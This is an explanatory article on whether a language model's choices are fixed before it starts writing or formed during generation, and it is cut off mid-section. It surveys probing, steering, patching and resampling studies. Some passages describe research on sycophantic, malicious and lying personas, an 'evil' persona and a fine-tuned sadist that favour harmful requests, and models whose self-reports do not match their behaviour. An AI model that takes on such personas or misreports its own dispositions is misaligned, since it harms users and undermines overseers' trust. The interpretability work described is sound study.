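# Where a language model's behaviour is determined: before it starts writing or while it writes

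## How a prompt becomes behaviour, and what "determined before generation" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. When a user sends a message, the network processes all of it before it starts writing, and each piece it writes becomes input for the next. Suppose a user offers the model a choice between a sure £50 and an even chance of £110, and the model picks the gamble. If it picks gambles across many different prompts, it has a disposition, a stable tendency to behave one way. If training produced the disposition, researchers call it a learned preference.

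The pick may have been settled while the network was still processing the offer, or during the reply. The timing bears on whether anyone could predict the behaviour before it appears, and on how far to trust a model's statements about its own tendencies. But "determined before generation" can mean several things, and the mechanics of generation show where they differ.

### From the prompt to the first token

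*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how a language model processes a prompt. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Chat software adds its own markers, including an end-of-turn token that closes the user's message. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each token position has one running vector, and every layer reads it and adds its result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this idea under the name residual stream. The numbers in the stream at a given layer and position are called activations.

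Information moves between positions through attention. Each position produces a query vector, which the network compares with the key vectors of that position and the earlier ones. The network then uses the resulting weights to average those positions' value vectors. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, the context is "refund order please", and the last position gives the three words weights of 0.309, 0.440 and 0.251. Because no position can draw on later ones, only the last position of a prompt can gather information from all of it. This is why researchers often take readings at the end-of-turn token or just after it.

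To choose the next token, the network multiplies the final vector at the last position by an output matrix and obtains one score, or logit, for each entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities, with a temperature T that sharpens or flattens them:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If four candidate tokens have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, their probabilities at temperature T = 1 are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to these probabilities, so here it would choose one of the other three more than a third of the time. The top token's probability rises to 0.869 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at a temperature of 2.

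### From the first token to the whole reply

In decoding, the software appends the chosen token to the context, the network computes a new set of probabilities, and the loop repeats until the reply ends. The network keeps the keys and values of every token in a store called the KV cache, so it does not have to process the prompt again at each step. According to *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of how software manages this cache, each attention layer writes a key and a value for every prompt token during prompt processing ("prefill"). At each decoding step, the newest token's query reads all of the stored entries before the network adds one more per layer. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the survey gives a cache size of about 320 KiB per token, or 40 GiB for a prompt of 128K tokens.

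No position can draw on later ones, so the entries for the prompt do not change during decoding. The model generates each token of the response using these entries and a growing set of entries for the response. The prompt's entries span all of its positions and layers, so a researcher who examines the residual stream at the end-of-turn token is looking at only one of many positions. Prompt-time representation means the activations that exist after the network has processed the prompt and before it has produced any of the response. The same layers, with the same weights, process the prompt and generate the response, so these activations do not come from a special planning stage.

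Write x for the prompt and y for a reply made of tokens y_1, y_2 and so on. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens already written:

P(y|x) = ∏ P(y_t | x, y_<t)

Rege (2026) pictures this as a tree in *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training*. The root is the prompt, each later node is a partial reply (a prefix), each branch is a possible next token, and a complete reply is a path from the root to a leaf. The probability of a behaviour, such as taking the gamble, is the sum of P(y|x) over all the replies that contain it. The probabilities of all the possible final behaviours make up the outcome distribution. The root has one, and so does each later node.

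The outcome distribution at the root depends only on the weights, the prompt and the decoding settings. In that sense the prompt "determines" every behaviour of every language model, or at least its probability. This is a weak sense, because the distribution can be fixed without the model ever computing it. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 9.5 × 10^93 possible continuations of only 20 tokens, as Hydari and Iqbal calculate, and no step of the network's computation adds up their probabilities. Similarly, a chess position and the rules of the game fix whether White can force a win, even if no one has worked it out.

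### Four claims

Someone who states that a model's choice was determined before it started writing may mean any of the following.

- The behaviour is readable: an observer with access to the prompt-time activations can predict it.
- The activations are causal: changing them would change the behaviour.
- The outcome is near-certain: given the prompt, one behaviour is far more probable than the rest.
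- The computation is complete: the work that selects the behaviour is over before the first token, and the text only carries it out.

Completeness is the strongest of these, since it roughly implies the other three and none of them implies it. For example, a competent model asked to multiply 347 by 26 and show the working is near-certain to reach 9,022, but its activations may not represent that number anywhere until it has written 6,940 and 2,082 and can add them. Causation is also possible without near-certainty. If an intervention on the prompt's activations moves the chance of a gamble from 40% to 60%, it has had a real effect, but the model could still choose either way.

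Readability is the easiest claim for researchers to test, but it shows little on its own. The complete prompt-time state and the weights are enough to run the rest of the generation, so a predictor of unlimited power could recover the outcome distribution from that state for any model and any behaviour by running the generation itself. A result is informative only when the predictor is too simple to do this. Even then, the predictor may have picked up a correlate. If a model is cautious about medicine and bold about sport, a predictor that detects the topic will forecast caution fairly well without detecting whatever produces it.

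Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two reasons why activations might carry information about later text. In pre-caching, the network computes something that doesn't help with the present token because it will help with later ones. In breadcrumbs, the features that best serve the present token happen to serve later ones too. To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models, in which the training signal could not reward an earlier position for helping a later one. On an artificial task that required preparation, ordinary training reached an error of 0.0074, while myopic training reached 1.26, no better than always answering zero, so transformers (the architecture behind these models) can learn to prepare. In ordinary language, small models such as GPT-2 performed only slightly worse with myopic training, which favours the breadcrumbs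 explanation, though pre-caching mattered more in larger models such as Pythia 2.8B.

Later evidence on planning ahead is mixed. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found that in Google's Gemma 2, the features most attributable to pre-caching contributed less to predictions up to five tokens ahead than directly useful features did. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the planning horizon depends on the task. In models trained on artificial grammars, the computation before output was informative mainly about the next few tokens, while in models trained to find paths it was informative about much later ones. These studies used small models or measured short distances, so they do not rule out long-range plans in larger systems. They do show that successfully predicting later output from prompt-time activations is not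 by itself evidence of a plan.

### How much of a behaviour the prompt accounts for

Near-certainty can be put in numbers. Let B equal 1 if the model shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not, and let p(x) be the probability of the behaviour given prompt x. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies the law of total variance to the scores of language models, and for a yes/no behaviour the same law reads:

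Var(B) = Var_x[p(x)] + E_x[p(x)(1 − p(x))]

The first term on the right is the variance between prompts. The second is the average variance between samples from the same prompt.

Suppose half the prompts in a set give the behaviour a probability of 0.95 and the other half give it a probability of 0.05. Overall the behaviour occurs half the time, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each prompt's probability is 0.45 from the average, so the variance between prompts is 0.45² = 0.2025, or 81% of the total. The remaining 0.0475 comes from sampling.

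If every prompt instead gives a probability of 0.5, the total variance is again 0.25, but all of it comes from sampling and none from differences between prompts. A predictor reading the prompt-time activations could still output the correct probability for every prompt, but it could not forecast which outcome would be sampled. If a researcher scored it against single sampled replies, it would be right half the time and look like a failure, whereas the best possible predictor in the 0.95/0.05 case would be right 95% of the time.

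The percentage measures how much the chosen prompts differ from each other, so it can be zero even when each prompt leaves one likely outcome. If every prompt gave a probability of 0.95, for example, prompts would again account for none of the variance. The sampling term shows how uncertain the outcome is on a typical prompt. It is 0.0475 in this case and 0.25 when every prompt gives an even chance. The percentage also depends on what counts as a different prompt. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits the variance of right and wrong answers between the underlying question, changes made to the prompt, and repeated runs. In a two-way split between prompts and runs, a behaviour that depends heavily on phrasing would count as prompt-determined, though few people would call it a stable disposition.

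### Why greedy decoding does not show an early decision

Many experiments use greedy decoding because it gives one reply, and so one label, per prompt. Under greedy decoding, p(x) is 0 or 1 for every x, so the sampling term is zero and the prompt accounts for all of the variance. This follows from the decoding rule, whatever happens inside the network. For example, a model multiplying 347 by 26 gives the same answer on every greedy run, but it may still need each line of working to get there. A fixed random seed also makes sampled text repeatable, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, but that doesn't show when a choice took shape either.

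Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it can also hide that another answer had a substantial probability. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) describes a physics question put to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. At the token where the reply first stated the answer, the digit 9 had a probability of 54% and the digit 8 had a probability of 29%.

In practice, even greedy output is not always repeatable. Computers round their arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the hardware and on which other requests the server is handling at the same time. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy runs across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, and found that accuracy varied substantially in the 16-bit BF16 number format but hardly at all in 32-bit precision.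 Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the software routine that computes attention and got different text on 39 to 55 percent of prompts. The wording can change without the behaviour changing, but where a rounding error is enough to reverse a choice, the prompt had left the alternatives almost equally likely.

### The methods and what each can show

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property from activations. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at the end of the prompt. They then generated replies with greedy decoding and trained probes to predict features of each reply, such as its length or the animal in a story. A successful probe shows that a simple model can extract the information from the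 activations, but not that the network uses it, and Dong and colleagues leave that causal question open. They also note that labels from greedy replies may miss what happens under sampling, and propose training on averages over several sampled replies or on whole distributions.

Steering tests whether a representation causes a behaviour. Researchers choose a direction v, often the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of texts, and replace an activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) explains that steering only the prompt tokens affects the reply through attention, while steering that continues during decoding also changes the activations at generated positions directly. Only steering confined to the prompt therefore tests what the prompt-time representation does.

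A direction in a model's activations that distinguishes two kinds of case well may still be poor for steering. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that the direction that best separated the two kinds scored 0.156 on the study's measure of steering success and caused refusals and repetition, while a direction averaged from several probes scored 0.530. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) found that, in three instruction-tuned models, the strongest steering directions came from states in which the model was about to produce the behaviour. Some attempts also fail for reasons specific to the prompt or the concept. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) used 1.4 million steered replies and found that the first few tokens predicted success moderately well. A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that the activations play no part in the behaviour. A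 successful attempt shows that the behaviour responds to steering, but the steering may have put the network into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce.

Activation patching avoids part of that problem by using activations the network has produced. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, one that leads to the gamble and one that leads to the sure sum, and copies the activations at a chosen layer and position from the first run into the second. If the model now gambles, the copied activations were enough to change the choice in that setting. This doesn't show whether they carried a finished decision or, for example, the size of the prize, from which later steps still had to work out a decision.

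In prefix resampling, the researcher fixes the first part of a reply, generates the rest many times without altering the activations, and counts the outcomes. Repeating this at later points shows where the outcome distribution shifts. The commitment point is the point after which one behaviour stays dominant, by a threshold that each study sets for itself. Rege proves that returning to a chosen prefix can reveal much more than drawing fresh replies, because fresh replies contain that prefix only as often as the model happens to produce it. Resampling also works on models whose weights are secret, if the interface accepts a partial reply as input. It took about a million tokens for each reply that Bigelow and colleagues analysed, and its estimates are noisy. With 30 samples, the estimate for an outcome with a 50% probability has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Resampling shows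 when the outcome became nearly certain, but it cannot distinguish a decision already made from a predictable computation still to come.

Researchers can use LoRA adapters to locate the effect of training. LoRA fine-tuning leaves a large weight matrix unchanged and learns a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction needs 65,536 parameters, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix. Because the correction is separate, researchers can restrict it to certain layers, or switch it on during prompt processing and off during decoding, and see whether the learned preference survives. This shows where a trained change can act, but a preference that arose in the model's original training may be located elsewhere.

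Self-reports are the model's own statements about its dispositions, preferences or internal states. They are easy to collect, and researchers can check them against behaviour. When Dong and colleagues asked models to estimate the length of their replies, the estimates were far less accurate than those that probes extracted from the same models' activations. A model's activations can therefore contain information that the model cannot state. A self-report that matches behaviour is accurate, but the match does not show that the report is grounded, meaning caused by the same internal state that drives the behaviour.

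### What a model can draw on when asked about itself

Suppose someone then opens a new conversation and asks the model whether it tends to take risks. The network has its weights and the new prompt, but not the stored keys and values from the earlier conversation about the £50. It also doesn't have the words it wrote in that conversation, unless the software has copied them in.

If the preference takes effect while the model processes the prompt, the question about risk might evoke some of the same internal state as an actual gamble, and the answer could be based on that state. Early timing does not guarantee this, but experiments can test it. If instead the choice formed as the model wrote, because a sampled phrase about the upside led to a sentence in favour of the gamble and then to the gamble, the new conversation contains no trace of that phrase, and the answer cannot draw on that decision.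 The answer may still be accurate, for instance if the model learned some general regularity about similar systems in training. Where the odds at the end of the prompt were even, the most the model could correctly report is that it gambles about half the time, and generating text does not ensure that it has ever computed that figure.

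## Probing studies: what can be read before the model writes

Probes directly test only one of the four claims above, readability. Dong and colleagues probed for six features of a reply in the chat versions of Llama 2 (7B), Llama 3 (8B), Mistral (7B) and Qwen2 (7B), and in the base model behind each one. A base model has learned only to continue text, and developers train it further to make a chat model that follows instructions. The results show what kinds of information a small probe can find at the end of a prompt, but they are only indirect evidence about dispositions, because none of the six features is a preference or a lasting tendency.

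### Six features of a reply

Two of the features concern structure: the length of the reply in tokens and the number of steps in a worked solution to a maths problem. Two concern content: which animal the model brings into a story and which option it picks in a multiple-choice question after a one-sentence explanation. The remaining two are called "answer confidence" and "factual consistency", but both labels record correctness, the first for the model's answer to a hard question and the second for its verdict on whether a statement is true.

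Dong and colleagues discarded stories that named the animal in the first two words and replies that opened with the chosen option, because a feature that is clear from the first token would be a poor test of anything long-range. They also balanced the classes, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time for the four animals, 20% for the five options and 50% for correctness.

Each probe was a network with one hidden layer of between 1 and 1,024 units. The researchers trained probes on different layers of the language model, using 60% of the examples for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They reported the test score of the best combination of layer and probe size. Using more than 128 units did not improve performance on any task, and about 8 were enough for the two correctness tasks. Probes this small could not be generating the rest of the text themselves, so the information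 must have been in a fairly accessible form.

The probes beat the random baseline on all four classification tasks. For length and steps, Dong and colleagues report correlations between predicted and actual values. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and Spearman's measures how closely their rankings agree. The figures below are for Qwen2-7B. The "other dataset" column shows results for probes trained on one collection of prompts and tested on another of the same kind, for example two collections of maths problems.

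| Model and feature | Same dataset (Spearman / Pearson) | Other dataset (Spearman / Pearson) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, length | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.64 / 0.57 |
| Base model, length | 0.57 / 0.51 | 0.30 / 0.29 |
| Chat model, steps | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.66 / 0.55 |
| Base model, steps | 0.84 / 0.71 | 0.66 / 0.55 |

Squaring Pearson's coefficient gives the share of the variance that a linear fit explains. For the chat model's reply length, that share falls from 72% on the same dataset to 32% on the other one. For the base model, it falls from 26% to 8%. So some of what the probes learned carries over to new prompts, but much of it is specific to the dataset they were trained on.

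Dong and colleagues also compared probe scores for length and choice of animal across models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters from four families. They left out correctness because the larger models gave too few wrong answers. Larger models had better scores within a family, but size did not predict scores across families.

To enlarge the dataset, the researchers cut replies off partway, recorded the activations at the cut and computed new labels for these examples. All these scores may therefore mix readings from the end of the prompt with readings from inside the reply. This could make length easier to predict, since if a probe could detect how much the model had already written, that would help it estimate how much was left.

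### The fall and recovery during a reply

In a separate analysis, Dong and colleagues probed for choice of animal and for correctness at evenly spaced points through the replies. Probe accuracy was high near the start, fell in the middle and recovered towards the end. If the model had fixed its answer at the end of the prompt and held on to it, one might expect accuracy to have stayed level or risen. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model outlines the reply, then attends to local wording, and then brings the reply to a coherent finish.

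The text itself can explain the recovery, because by then it has narrowed the possibilities. A story that has mentioned a burrow and long ears is probably about a rabbit. The fall doesn't show that the model lost the information or changed its decision, because the keys and values stored at the end of the prompt are still available to every later token. The activations at a mid-reply position may contain only what is needed to predict the next word, while the earlier information stays where it was. A probe that reads one position at a time cannot distinguish this from a decision that has weakened.

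### The model's own forecast

Dong and colleagues also had the models forecast their own replies. For length, they prompted each model to estimate the number of tokens in its reply before answering, and they gave base models worked examples with the correct counts. They then compared each estimate with the length of the model's earlier reply, from a separate run without the request for an estimate. The base models' estimates had almost no rank correlation with the true lengths, and the chat models did only slightly better. In forecasting the animal, base models were at or below chance, and chat models did little better.

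The probes did much better than the models' own estimates, but the comparison favours the probes. Each probe was trained on a large set of prompts paired with the lengths of its model's replies, while the model itself had at most a few examples. Asking for an estimate also changes the prompt, and so possibly the reply, but the estimate was scored against the reply to the original prompt. A token count is also an odd quantity to ask for, since ordinary text does not show where the tokenizer divides it. The experiment shows that these models did not turn the available information into a correct statement when asked, but it does not show whether they could learn to with as much feedback as the probes had.

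### Traits of character

Closer to a disposition is the work of Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) in *Persona Vectors*, on traits such as sycophancy, malice and the tendency to make things up, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They wrote pairs of system prompts (the instructions that precede a conversation), one encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it, and had the model answer the same questions under both. They then averaged the activations over the tokens of the replies that showed the trait, did the same for the replies that did not, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is the persona vector v. To use it as a predictor, they took the activation h at the last token of a new prompt and computed its projection, the distance it extends in the direction of the vector:

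s = h · v / ‖v‖

A second language model scored how strongly each reply showed the trait. The projection, taken before the reply began, correlated with that score. However, the system prompts in this test ranged from strongly discouraging the trait to strongly encouraging it, and the correlation came mainly from the difference between these kinds of prompt. The correlation was weaker among prompts of the same kind.

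An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose half the prompts encourage a trait and half discourage it. The projection averages +1 in one half and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each half. The trait scores average 70 and 30, with a standard deviation of 10 within each half. Even if projection and score are completely unrelated within each half, the correlation over all the prompts is

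r = (1 × 20) / √(1.25 × 500) = 0.80

A measure that detects only which kind of instruction the model received could thus produce a correlation of 0.80, and anyone could get the same information by reading the system prompt. Cases where no instruction mentions the trait, but the model's behaviour still varies between prompts, are more informative about a stable preference. For those cases, the relevant correlation is the weaker one, measured within one kind of prompt.

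### How far ahead the signal reaches

Exact words are much harder to predict than coarse properties of a whole reply, such as its length, correctness or malice. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, sampled 1,200 passages of ordinary text, had Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B continue them, and trained linear probes to predict the token that each model would produce a given number of steps later. A prediction counted as correct if the token was among the probe's top five predictions. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens it was about the same as that of a unigram baseline, which uses only how common each token is.

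This is consistent with the results on length. A network can represent that a reply will be long, or about a fox, without representing its eighth word. When studying a preference, the coarse property is usually the one of interest, since whether the model recommends the gamble matters more than how it words the recommendation. But the result does rule out one version of prompt-time determination, in which the whole reply can be read word for word from the activations before the model starts writing.

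The distance also depends on the task, as *Internal Planning in Language Models* found in small models. That study measured it without a trained classifier. The researchers compressed groups of activations into a limited set of codes and computed the mutual information between codes from the prompt and codes from later steps:

I(A;B) = Σ p(a,b) log [ p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

The mutual information between A and B is zero when they are independent and grows the more that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In the artificial grammar, the figure ten tokens after the first was about a fifth of its starting value. In the path-finding task, each prompt listed the connections in a network of numbered points, and the model had to write a route from a fixed start to a fixed goal. On short routes, the computation before output contained more information about the second intermediate point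 than about the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, where fewer options are open.

The same study found information about routes that the model did not take. Each network contained two correct routes and one decoy, which shared no intermediate points. With short routes and ordinary next-token training, when the model wrote one correct route, its earlier activations carried 7.6 times as much information about the other correct route as about the decoy. For longer routes, which the model solved only 60% of the time, the ratio was 1.45. Information about an answer can therefore be present before generation even if the model then gives a different one. A probe trained to find the unused route might succeed without showing which route the model was going to write.

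In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu et al. (2026) train a probe to test whether a model's activations encode a plan for the whole chain of thought or only support its next steps.

### Rhymes and the line break

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to end with a word that rhymes with the end of the first, so that word is constrained in advance, and the words before it have to lead up to it. Anthropic researchers (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku using transcoders, which are components trained to imitate parts of the network in a more interpretable form. Ma and Rui describe the result as evidence that the information governing the rhyme moved to the line break before the model had written any of the second line. Training transcoders takes a great deal of computing, so Ma and Rui looked for the same thing in open-weight models with tools that need less computing.

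They gave the models first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and trained linear probes to predict the word that would end the second line. That word came about eight tokens after the line break on average. Probes had found nothing useful that far ahead in ordinary text, but they did far better on these rhyming lines. The signal was concentrated at the last word of the first line and at the line break. Probes on the opening tokens of the second line did much worse, although those tokens are nearer to the rhyme. This drop resembles the mid-reply fall that Dong and colleagues found. The advantage of the line break over the next token grew with model size in the Gemma family, from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. It was not clearly above zero in Qwen3 and Llama models of up to 8 billion.

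On this evidence alone, the larger models from all three families seem to plan their rhymes at the line break. Ma and Rui then used activation patching to test whether the information there had any effect. They ran a model on two first lines that differed in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", copied the activations at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, and counted how often the model's second line rhymed with "fear". In one case, the model continued a second line beginning "and hoped that" with "someone would appear".

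Patching every layer at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in 76% of samples from Qwen3-32B, 75% from Llama-3.1-70B and 85% from Gemma-3-27B. At the line break, patching changed it in 1%, 2% and 67%, respectively. Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B showed a clear effect at the line break. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, probes could read the rhyme better at the line break than at the next token, but patching the line break changed the rhyme in none of the 100 samples.

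Steering gave the same result. Adding a direction for a different rhyme at the line break produced that rhyme in 85% to 95% of cases across layers 30 to 40 in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in the other two large models. In Gemma-3-27B, the position that controls the rhyme shifts from the last word to the line break at around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads, the units that move information between positions. Passing the altered rhyme through only those heads changed the outcome in 57% of samples, close to the 63% from replacing the whole residual stream at the best single layer. These estimates are rough because they rest on five pairs of first lines, and the rate for individual pairs at the best layer ranged from 40% to 90%.

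The other models still rhymed, so they must have obtained the rhyme in another way. The patching results suggest that they went back to the word "fright" when producing the rhyming word. The presence of "fright" in the input does not mean that the models had already chosen "night" or "light" to match it. The information at the line break was readable, but these interventions found no sign that the models used it.

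### Before the word, but during the reply

In Ma and Rui's probing experiment, the first line is part of the prompt, so the line break is the last thing the model processes before it starts writing. A reading taken there is therefore a prompt-time reading. If a user instead asks for a couplet about a storm, the model writes the first line itself, and the line break is part of the reply.

Suppose the first line of a rhyming poem could end in "night", "rain" or "roar", each with a probability of about a third. No rhyme is settled at the end of the user's message, because the model hasn't yet written the word to rhyme with. "Light" and "fright" become likely endings for the second line only after sampling picks "night". If the network then selects "light" at the line break, it makes that choice during decoding, but several tokens before it writes the word. A second run from the same request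 might end its first line in "rain" and plan for "pane".

A plan found partway through a reply is therefore evidence that the model was looking ahead from that point, but it doesn't show how much the prompt had already determined. A model might likewise write an opening sentence about the attractive prize, choose the gamble at the full stop, and then write a paragraph leading up to that choice. A probe at the full stop could predict the choice well, while a probe at the end of the prompt could at best estimate its probability.

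### Whether the probe reads a plan or the prompt

A successful probe may have detected the topic, difficulty or wording of the prompt rather than a plan. Suppose a model gives cautious answers to 90% of medical questions and 20% of sports questions, and bold answers to the rest. On equal numbers of each, a predictor that uses only the topic, guessing "cautious" for medicine and "bold" for sport, will be right 85% of the time. A probe that also scores 85% does better than always guessing "cautious", which would score 55%, but no better than the topic alone.

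All six of Dong and colleagues' features could be explained this way. Requests for an essay get longer replies than questions that ask for a date. Hard problems take more steps, and models get more of them wrong. On an easy multiple-choice question the model will usually pick the correct option, so a probe that detects the correct option will also predict the model's choice. Dong and colleagues found that correctness was readable from almost every layer after the first few, as we would expect if the probe were picking up the difficulty of the question. Their random baseline does not address this problem. Testing on a second dataset rules out cues found only in the first, but difficulty is a cue in both sets of maths problems.

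The objection is especially clear when the prompt states the property that the probe predicts. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow length instructions, with targets of 10 to 4,000 words. They then probed Qwen2.5-7B at the first generated token for the length of the final reply. The signal appeared at around layer 10 and was strongest in the version trained with their method, which they interpret as better planning. But the training also brought replies closer to the requested length, cutting the deviation score on one benchmark from 30.96 to 10.80. A probe that only recovered the requested number would therefore also have predicted reply length more accurately, even if the model's planning had not changed.

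No control can show that a prompt-time probe has found something that was absent from the prompt. For a given model the activations h are a function of the prompt x, so once the whole prompt is known they add no information about the behaviour B:

I(B; h | x) = 0

Researchers can test whether a simpler description of the prompt would predict the behaviour equally well. One way is to pass the same prompts through a separate text encoder, a network that turns text into vectors, and train an identical probe on its output. Gilg and colleagues use this baseline in their work on preferences. If the two probes predict equally well, the prediction required nothing specific to the model under study. If the probe on the model's own activations does better, those activations make information accessible that a general encoding of the text does not, although that information could still be how difficult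 this model finds the question.

Another approach is to hold the suspected cue fixed. The within-kind correlation for persona vectors holds the type of instruction fixed. In the path-finding study, the decoy's points appear in the prompt just as those of the correct routes do, so their appearance there cannot explain why the activations carried more information about the unused correct route than about the decoy. Ma and Rui compared neighbouring positions and used ordinary text as a control, which shows that their rhyme signal is not a general feature of the activations. They acknowledge that the activations at the line break might contain information about the first line's last word that no later step uses, and the patching results suggest that this was the case in most of their models. They also patched the last word of the first line with zeros, or with activations from an unrelated sentence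 about the weather. Neither produced the target rhyme more than occasionally, so the effect of patching depended on the particular word and not on the disturbance to the activations.

For a learned preference, the cleanest control is to keep the prompts identical and change the model. Chen, Arditi and colleagues gave the same questions to models fine-tuned on different datasets and measured how far each model's average activation at the last prompt token had moved along a persona vector. Larger shifts correlated with stronger expression of the trait. Because the prompts were identical, their topic and difficulty cannot explain the differences between models. The result shows that training left a readable trace before generation, but because it compares averages for whole models, it does not show that the trace determines any single reply.

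## Intervention studies: changing a choice through the prompt's representation

In most of the models Ma and Rui tested, the line break contained readable information about the coming rhyme, but replacing that information left the rhyme unchanged. A preference that a probe can read at the end of a prompt may likewise accompany the model's choice without causing it. The fullest test so far is *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026), which studied choices between tasks in two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B.

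### From choices to a score

Gilg and colleagues showed the model two tasks at a time, such as a maths problem and a request for a story, and had it choose one to complete. The 6,000 tasks came from real chat logs, standard instruction sets, competition maths, and collections of harmful or ethically awkward requests. The researchers randomised the order within each pair so that a tendency to pick the first option would not favour any particular task on average.

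They then converted the choices into one number per task, its utility, with a Thurstonian model. This treats the value of task i on any occasion as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ_i and spread σ_i. The chance that the model picks task i over task j is then

P(i over j) = Φ((μ_i − μ_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If two means differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model should pick the better task about 76% of the time. The fitting procedure finds the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. A utility is therefore a summary of behaviour, whichever stage of training produced the tendency.

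### Reading the score from one task

To see whether the model's activations contained this score, the researchers presented each task alone and recorded the residual stream at the end of the prompt. For Gemma they used the end-of-turn token, and for Qwen the last token before the reply, where the probe did slightly better. They trained a linear probe to predict the utility μ from the activations x:

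μ̂ = w · x + b

The probe's weights w are called the preference vector. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier write-up of the project, points out that the probe cannot have learned to detect a decision between two tasks, because each of these prompts contained only one. The probe detects something closer to a value that could feed into such a decision.

On tasks the probe had not seen, predicted and measured utilities correlated at r = 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When the researchers tested the probe on a topic left out of its training data entirely, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. The text-encoder baseline, which here used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, did worse on both models, by a wider margin on unfamiliar topics. The encoder did better than the preference vector, however, at separating harmful requests from harmless ones at the end of the user's message.

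A stricter check keeps the task fixed and changes the model's preference. Gilg and colleagues added sentences such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" to the prompt and compared the change in probe score with the change in choices. For tasks about the subject named, the two correlated at about 0.95. This could reflect little more than the stated liking, but the correlation was still 0.88 for prompts with conflicting preferences, such as a maths problem about cheese for a character who loves maths and finds cheese tedious. Those prompts do not specify which preference should win.

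### The evil persona

A persona is a character that a model plays, either by default (the helpful assistant) or because a prompt describes one. Gilg and colleagues prompted Gemma to play an "evil" persona who enjoys other people's suffering. Gemma's utilities under this persona correlated slightly negatively (−0.15) with those of the default assistant.

The researchers paired 500 harmful requests with harmless versions on the same topics, supplied a reply that fulfilled each request, and read the probe at the end of that reply. On average, the harmless version scored 4.52 higher under the default persona, but the harmful one scored 1.15 higher under the evil persona. The text-encoder probe still scored the harmless version higher under the evil persona, although the margin fell from 3.23 to 1.01. The same direction in Gemma's activations therefore seems to mark what the current persona favours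 rather than a fixed property such as harmlessness.

This reversal was measured after a full reply, so it is not a prompt-time result. At the end of the user's message, the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank in both models but did not reverse. In Qwen it did not reverse at the end of the reply either. A reversal did appear at the end of the user's message when the probe was tested on true and false statements. Gemma's probe normally scored true statements about 1.9 standard deviations above false ones, but under a compulsive liar persona it scored false statements higher by a similar amount.

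The probe trained on the default assistant also predicted the evil persona's utilities, at r = 0.24, which explains only about 6% of their variance. Assuming that the evil persona shared the assistant's preferences would have given r = −0.15. Gilg and colleagues made the same comparison for all 42 ordered pairs of seven personas in Gemma, and each time the probe's correlation was higher than the correlation between the two personas' utilities.

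Results were mixed for personas created by training instead of a prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the ordinary model beat the corresponding baseline for all eleven character-trained versions. But when Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadist, the ordinary model's probe gave predictions that correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities. A probe trained on the sadist gave predictions that correlated at 0.05 with the ordinary model's utilities. A direction that works across prompted characters may therefore fail to predict preferences that come from training.

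### Steering one task against the other

For the causal test, Gilg and colleagues put two tasks in a prompt, added the preference vector to the activations at one task's tokens, and subtracted it at the other's. They edited activations only in the prompt and set the strength c as a fraction of the average size of the residual stream. They used 150 pairs from the test tasks, in both orders, favouring each task in turn.

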